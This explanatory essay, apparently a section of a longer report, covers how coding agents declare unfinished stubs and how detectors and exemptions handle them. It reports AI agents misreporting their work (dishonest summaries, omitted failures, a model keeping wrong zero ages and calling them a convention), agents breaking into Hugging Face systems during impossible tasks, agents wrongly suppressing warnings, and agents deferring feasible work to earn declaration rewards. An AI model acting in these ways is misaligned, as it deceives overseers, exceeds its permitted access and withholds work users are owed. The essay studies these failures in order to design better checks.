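A system card is a developer's report on how a new AI model performed in safety and capability tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of whether models disclose failures when they summarise coding work. The model receives a record of an earlier session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, requested features left unimplemented, or design decisions made without approval. It then has to write a status report or a pull request description. Some requests begin by praising the work.

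Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled its user, so the test is meant to tempt models to do the same. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than all the other versions tested.

This is the closest of these tests to an agent's list of stubs. It still differs from real use, because the model summarises another model's session, and it may be easier to report another model's failure than its own. Anthropic also notes that the sessions are shorter than real ones with similar problems, though it expects the ranking of the models to carry over.

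A model can mention a problem and still play it down. In another test, a script counted people with no recorded age as zero years old, which distorted the average. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and told the user. Mythos 5 mentioned the zeros and their effect, but kept them and called them a convention. An agent that did the same in a stub list would describe "`fx_rate()` always returns 1.0" as a design choice, even though nobody had made that choice.

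The wording used for a behavior also affects whether models admit to it. Anthropic gave models problems whose answers were in files the models weren't supposed to use. When the instructions called using these files "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention it in their final explanation, though most confessed when asked directly afterwards. Even when explicitly told to report leaked information, Mythos 5 failed to do so in around 25% of the episodes in which it had seen some. For stubs, a neutral heading such as "Unfinished work" is probably better than "Violations" or "Shortcuts taken".

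Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) measures false reports during training. An automated classifier flagged episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. In the training environments the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%.

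The classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, so the true rates are higher. It could miss a report that correctly lists `refund()` but leaves out `fx_rate()`, because nothing in the report contradicts the agent's work.

Anthropic had another model put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions and scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did, but its scores for important omissions and for failing to disclose bad or lazy work were broadly similar to those of other recent models. Here too, agents seem to be improving faster at not claiming a stub is finished than at mentioning it.

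### When declaring is too cheap

Developers may soon reward agents directly for admitting that a task can't be done. According to Gomez, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face when they faced impossible tasks in an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes and proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

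If such a grader can't tell a broken task from a difficult one, it will also reward agents for stopping at difficult ones. The equivalent with stubs is over-declaration, where an agent could do the work but defers it because admitting the gap is easy. Suppose the agent could write `print_receipt()` in a few minutes but lists it as "deferred to a later release". The entry accurately describes the code, so a check against the code will pass. If the agent also filed an issue for the function, the entry would look more legitimate, but the delay would be no more necessary.

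In the payoff model, if the reward for declaring a stub is 5, the agent will attempt a function only when its chance of success is above 70%. If the reward is 6.5, the chance has to be above 85%. Both rewards are within the acceptable range for the original function, which the agent has a 90% chance of finishing, but they would lead it to give up on harder work.

Much of this comes from the assumption that a failed attempt earns nothing. If the agent can try, fail and then earn the same 5 points for declaring what is left, it does better to attempt any function with a chance of success above 40%:

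```text
declare at once:          5
try, declare if it fails: 10s + 5(1 - s) - 2
trying is better when:    s > 0.4
```

A team or a training grader should therefore give at least as much credit for a stub declared after a real attempt as for one declared at the start. The agent can declare the later stub only if it notices that its attempt failed, which is another reason to have tests that the agent didn't write.

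The available studies offer little evidence of over-declaration. Gomez checked whether reporting a problem had become a way of giving up. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither the tool nor the policy and 52.5% with both. The model that reported most often did so in 53.3% of its runs with both, and the runs in which it reported were longer than its others. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault. But every problem on which agents had the tool had a faulty checker, so the study can't show how often they would have reported a fault in a sound but difficult task.

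Gomez also cites a study of 13 models, most of which recognised fewer than half of the situations where they should have stopped. So agents may currently be more likely to continue with impossible tasks than to abandon feasible ones. Training that rewards agents for declaring stubs could change that, but none of these experiments included such training.

One remedy is to give credit only for stubs marked as approved in records that people control. This works well for planned stubs such as `refund()`, which the lead engineer has already decided the agent shouldn't write yet. It works badly when the agent has tried to write the code and failed, because the engineer may refuse to approve the stub. If the declaration then earns nothing, the agent would have earned more by hiding the stub, at least if 40% of hidden stubs are caught.

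The team can avoid this by rewarding every accurate declaration and giving a larger reward for approved ones. The smaller reward only has to exceed what hiding earns on average, which depends on the detector's catch rate. At a catch rate of 40%, the reward has to be above 4, which may be enough to draw an agent away from difficult work. At 60%, hiding earns only 1, so a reward of 2 would be enough. Honest work would then earn more than declaring whenever the chance of success was above 40%, even if a failed attempt earned nothing.

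A limit on deferrals is simpler to run. For example, a team could allow two unapproved stubs in each pull request. But an agent with three real obstacles would then have a reason to hide one. Reaching the limit should therefore pause the work and bring in a person, and the agent should not lose credit for declaring the third stub. The limit should also count stubbed functions instead of list entries, so that one vague entry can't cover fourteen functions.

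The agent can also supply evidence for its reason. "The bank's server rejected the password" is easy to check against a log of the failed request, which an agent can't produce without at least trying to connect. "Too complex for this change" is harder to check, so the team could pick a few functions deferred for reasons like that each week and ask a second agent to write them with the same tools and time limit. If the second agent's versions regularly pass tests that a person wrote, the first agent is probably deferring too much.

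## Do declarations reduce false positives?

Exempting declared stubs should spare a team some unnecessary flags, but it can also let silent stubs through. The first effect shows up in precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and the second in recall, the share of real problems that the detector flags. For a merge gate, a real problem is a stub that the agent didn't declare or that nobody approved. A flag on `fx_rate()` is therefore correct, while a flag on a declared and approved `refund()` is a false positive.

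### An example with 100 flags

Suppose a detector raises 100 flags. Of these, 40 are on silent stubs that nobody approved, 35 are on declared and approved stubs, and 25 are on legitimate constants, such as the number of decimal places in the euro. Also suppose the program has no other problem stubs, so recall is 100%. A real detector would start with lower recall, because most detectors miss functions like `fx_rate()`.

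The team then switches on exemptions. The detector matches 30 of the 35 approved stubs to their approvals but fails to match the other five, perhaps because the agent moved those functions to a new file.

| Exempt | Flags left | Flags on silent stubs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| 30 approved stubs | 70 | 40 | 57% | 100% |
| 30 approved stubs and, by mistake, 5 silent stubs | 65 | 35 | 54% | 87.5% |
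| All 35 approved stubs | 65 | 40 | 62% | 100% |

The mistake in the third row could happen if one approval covered a whole class, or if the agent wrote some approvals itself. It lowers precision by only 3 points, although five silent stubs now pass the gate. Precision would fall back to 40% only if the detector exempted 20 silent stubs, half of the total, so a team that tracked only precision could miss most of the damage.

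Declarations don't help with the 25 functions that return constants, because these functions are finished and an agent can't truthfully declare them as stubs. Precision therefore can't exceed 62%, even if the detector matches every approved stub. To raise it further, the team needs a separate way to record that a constant is correct.

Exemptions may also save less time than they seem to. If dismissing an unnecessary flag takes four minutes, 30 exemptions save two hours, or 24 minutes for each of the five silent stubs that got through. The harm from a wrong exchange rate on a live payment page would far outweigh those 24 minutes. Someone also had to approve the 30 stubs. If the detector checks only new code, each stub raises one flag, and approving the stub takes about as long as dismissing the flag. Exemptions save more time when the detector scans the whole program every night and would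 otherwise repeat the same flags.

The effect of exempting declared stubs also depends on what the detector flags. A detector that searches mainly for admissions of unfinished work, as the INCOMPLETE rule does, will flag more declared stubs and fewer silent ones. Exemptions would remove most of its false positives but leave it with little to report.

The direct way to measure whether declarations reduce false positives is to run one detector twice on the same code, with exemptions on and then off. A search of the research on detectors and suppressed warnings found no such trial, though one may exist. The closest evidence is about suppressions, which exempt code from a linter's warnings in much the same way.

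### What happens to suppressions over time

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that silence the Python linter Pylint in ten open-source projects. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the newest versions, 952 (50.8%) no longer hid any warning. This can happen when somebody fixes the problem but forgets to remove the comment, or when the linter changes. Pylint renamed its rule `broad-except` to `broad-exception-caught`, and all 99 suppressions in the sample that used the old name had stopped working. An approval that cites a detector's rule by name could break in the same way, and the false positive would come back.

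A useless suppression had no warning to suppress on the day of the count, but it may have been correct for years. The 50.8% therefore doesn't measure how many real problems the projects were missing.

A suppression comment can do harm later, if new problems appear under it. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression later hid additional warnings, at least 184 in all. Six of these suppressions had been useless beforehand. One comment at the top of a test file covered three warnings at first and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who edited the file when the new warnings appeared had not added the suppression and may not have known about it.

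The 59 cases are 3.8% of the histories, lower than the 14% of exemptions that were mistaken in the example (5 of 35). But the method counts only increases in the number of hidden warnings, so it misses a new problem that replaces an old one. The histories also come from ordinary development, where few people were trying to get past a gate.

Suppressions that applied to a whole file accounted for 34 of the 59 cases, although only 104 of the 1,873 suppressions in the newest versions had that scope. Single-line suppressions accounted for only 4 cases, although there were 1,027 of them. These figures support approving stubs one function at a time.

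Pylint can report useless suppressions, but the option is off by default. Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, replied to Archie Cobbs's proposal for a similar Java compiler warning about annotations that suppress nothing.

Most suppressions have little to do with unfinished code. Hu and colleagues collected 459 reasons for suppressions from commits, developers' replies and students' project reports. Work in progress accounted for 15 of them (3.3%), 13 of which came from student projects in Java. False positives accounted for 34.4%.

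An earlier study, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), found far fewer false positives among suppressed warnings in Java projects that use the linters FindBugs or SpotBugs. False positives made up 5% of the 368 suppressions sampled from configuration files and 4% of the 340 sampled from code annotations. Another 27% and 34%, respectively, hid correct warnings that the developers had put off dealing with. The rest hid warnings that fitted the rule but called for no change.

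Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define a false positive. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for wrong assumptions by the tool, while Hu and colleagues counted a linter's poor support for a library as a false positive. One faulty JavaScript parser also produced 51 of the 158 false positives in the newer study.

The postponed fixes are the closest match for stubs. Suppressing these warnings hides correct results, so the linter's output gets shorter without getting more accurate. A team that only counts flags before and after introducing declarations could mistake the loss of correct flags for a reduction in false positives.

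### When an agent writes the exemption

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) let an agent decide which warnings to suppress. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and investigated 1,000 warnings from the tool SonarQube in 106 Java projects. For each warning, it considered whether the rule applied, whether the developer might have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix would break anything. It then either fixed the code or suppressed the warning.

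The agent judged 304 of the warnings to be false positives. One of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand and found that 81 of 100 false-positive verdicts were right, compared with 186 of 191 verdicts that a warning was genuine. Roughly one suppression in five therefore hid a real problem. At that rate, a detector in the 100-flag example would exempt about 7 silent stubs along with the 30 approved ones, giving a precision of 52% and a recall of 82.5%.

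Automatic checks did not help catch these errors. Every change had to build, remove the warning without adding new ones, and pass the project's tests. A comment that silences a warning meets those conditions whether or not the warning was correct, and 303 of the 304 suppressions passed.

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from April 2025, so current agents may judge better. But it was assessing other people's code, and an agent assessing its own unfinished work has more incentive to be lenient.

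Filtering works better when a conventional analyser, rather than the language model, makes the final decision. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model examines a warning about the Linux kernel and builds a small program around the relevant code. A conventional analyser then tries to establish that the reported error can't occur there, and the warning is removed only if it succeeds. With four models, this method removed 78 to 102 false alarms (48.8% to 63.8%) and missed no confirmed bugs. When the models made the decision themselves, all four missed confirmed bugs.

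For stubs, a protected approval record could serve the same purpose as the analyser. GSD's deferral filter relies on a language model's judgement, so it is more like the method that missed bugs.

Suppressions can also pile up until a rule has no effect. *Codified-guidance-is-insufficient*, part of a catalogue of defects in AI-assisted code, describes a project called pollypm that turned on Ruff's rule against overly broad error handlers, the kind that hid the failure in `cancel_order()`. The project then accumulated 1,066 comments that silence the rule. The catalogue's entry on *swallowed exceptions* reports 278 flagged handlers in a single file. The catalogue doesn't establish whether a person or an agent wrote the comments. Silencing the rule removed false positives about those handlers, but it also removed any valid warnings.

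thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* tries to stop agents from doing this. It reports any suppression without a reason in the file's header, and any reason in the header without a matching suppression. The error message warns that a suppression requires human approval, but the linter checks only for the text, which an agent can write. The documentation has no figures on whether the rule changes what agents do.

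*AgenticTyper* (2026) suggests a way to handle the 25 constants. Its agents add types to old JavaScript projects and insert `@ts-expect-error` where they can't clear an error without changing the program's behaviour. The comment marks the error for human review if it reveals a bug, or gives a neutral explanation if the code is valid but hard to type. A stub detector could accept one label for "unfinished" and another for "correct as written". The second label would need as much checking as the first, because an agent could put it on `fx_rate()`.

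### When an agent obeys a false positive

Developers often ignore false positives, which leaves the code intact. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that language models tend to act on them. In one benchmark, a security tool flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to prioritize the task. Without the setting, a server can work in testing and fail only after deployment.

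An agent could react the same way to a flag on an approved `refund()` stub. If it cleared the flag with `return True`, the false positive would have produced a silent stub. The paper recommends filtering out alerts about required behaviour before the model sees them, because telling it to ignore them isn't enough. If a team's agents read the detector's output, preventing silent stubs may be a stronger reason for exemptions than the minutes saved.

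AI reviewers object to a lot of deliberate code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* reports 112 discussions in which developers defended the code as an intentional design decision, almost as many as the 114 in which they accepted the AI's feedback. The comments covered all kinds of code, so the counts don't show how many objections a stub declaration would have prevented.

### How many stubs carry a mark

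An exemption can remove a flag only if somebody has declared the stub. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how rarely models might declare stubs without being asked. In the study, four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) wrote C++ functions from 166 sections of public requirements documents. Each model worked once from a general prompt and once from a prompt that asked for secure code. The models wrote 5,145 functions in total. Stubs made up 27.8% of the functions written under the general prompt and 28.5% of those written under the security prompt.

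About two thirds of the stubs were the empty functions mentioned earlier. The others either did something trivial, such as printing a message or returning a constant, or contained wording like "in a real implementation". Probably no more than about a third of the stubs had such wording, and the share may be well below that. The categories don't give an exact figure, because a function containing only a TODO comment may have counted as empty.

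The security prompt made one model's stubs more visible: Qwen2.5-Coder 3B wrote fewer empty functions, but the share of its functions with placeholder wording rose from 4.8% to 9.9%. The prompt did not clearly reduce the number of stubs for any model. Nobody had approved Qwen's marked stubs, so a detector that exempted them all would have missed about twice as many with the security prompt as without it.

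A model's explanation could also make a stub look finished. When the smaller Qwen model had to validate a website's HTML, it described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries for the job, but the function it wrote contained some comments and `return true`.

The researchers sent compiler errors back to the models and asked again for missing or empty functions. After two rounds with three of the models, the share of planned functions that were stubs or missing fell from 28.1% to 16.5% under the general prompt. Flagging an unmarked stub can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent wasn't trying to hide it.

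These results may not transfer to leading agents. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, wrote each function from the requirements without a design step, and never ran tests. Nobody asked them to declare unfinished work. Leading agents would probably leave far fewer empty functions, but their stubs could be harder to recognise, like the special-case code in Ghosh's experiment.

Mahmud and colleagues also measured how well their stub detector worked, which few studies do. Two annotators read 100 functions, 60 of which the detector had flagged, without seeing its labels. One annotator counted 43 stubs, which gives the detector 65% precision and 91% recall. The other counted 57, which gives it 82% precision and 86% recall. The sample contained equal numbers of functions from five categories, so these rates don't apply to the models' ordinary output. Still, the two precision figures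 differ by 17 points, as much as the gain from exempting 30 approved stubs in the invented example.

### What one AI-run scan flagged

*Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code* describes Plothole, a tool that uses Mistral's Devstral model to look for TODOs, "fix later" comments and missing code. It reported 11 findings in a scan of 98 files. The developer then asked Claude Code, which had generated the code, to assess them.

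In its only high-severity finding, Plothole reported the comment "Get dashboard data" as an explicit TODO. According to Claude Code, the comment described finished code. A declaration could not have prevented this flag, since there was no stub to declare.

Four findings were in test files, where a stub may be finished work. Two of these cited `NotImplementedError`, although the files were in Go, which has no exceptions, so the word may have been part of test data. The other six findings concerned possible gaps in the program itself, including two logging functions with placeholder comments and a placeholder IP address. Exemptions could have removed these six findings if the owner had agreed to leave the gaps.

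Plothole also stopped another project's build over "incomplete" validation of API keys, the codes that identify a program to a service. The code did look up each key, but the comment above it began "For debugging", which made real security code look temporary. The right fix would have been to reword the comment.

The developer has not yet tested Plothole on code with known answers. The scans give examples of false positives but no precision figure, because Claude Code's assessment of its own work can't replace such a test.

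### An experiment with seeded stubs

Researchers could avoid arguments about labels by planting stubs whose status they already know. They would start with finished pull requests that have good tests, and replace some of the functions with:

- silent stubs, such as a function that always returns 1.0;
- stubs with an accurate declaration and a real approval;
- stubs with an accurate declaration but no approval;
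- stubs with a false approval, such as one that the agent wrote or one that belongs to another function.

To test whether declarations reduce false positives, researchers would leave the legitimate constants in the code and run the same detector on it under three rules. The first would exempt nothing, the second would exempt any declared stub, and the third would exempt a stub only if it matched an approval in a protected record. The difference between the second and third results would show how much the approval record adds. An AI detector would need several runs under each rule because its answers can vary.

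The sample has to be large enough to measure a loss of recall. If a rule wrongly exempts 5 of 40 silent stubs, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 27%. If it wrongly exempts 50 of 400, the range narrows to roughly 9% to 16%.

Reviewers would then decide whether to merge each pull request, without knowing which stubs the researchers had planted. Each reviewer should work under all three rules but never see the same pull request twice. The researchers would record the minutes spent and the number of silent stubs that reviewers let through. They should include the time spent writing and checking approvals, or the strictest rule will seem to take less time than it does. If the total time is no lower than without exemptions, declarations may improve precision without saving any work.

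Planted stubs can't show how agents respond to the rules, so a second stage should give agents real tasks and assign the rules at random. Some tasks should include an obstacle, such as a missing bank password, and others should be difficult but possible. Tests that the agents can't see would reveal silent stubs. The researchers could find unnecessary deferrals by checking whether agents under another rule finished the same function. The detector's precision won't reveal these deferrals, because the declarations may all be accurate.
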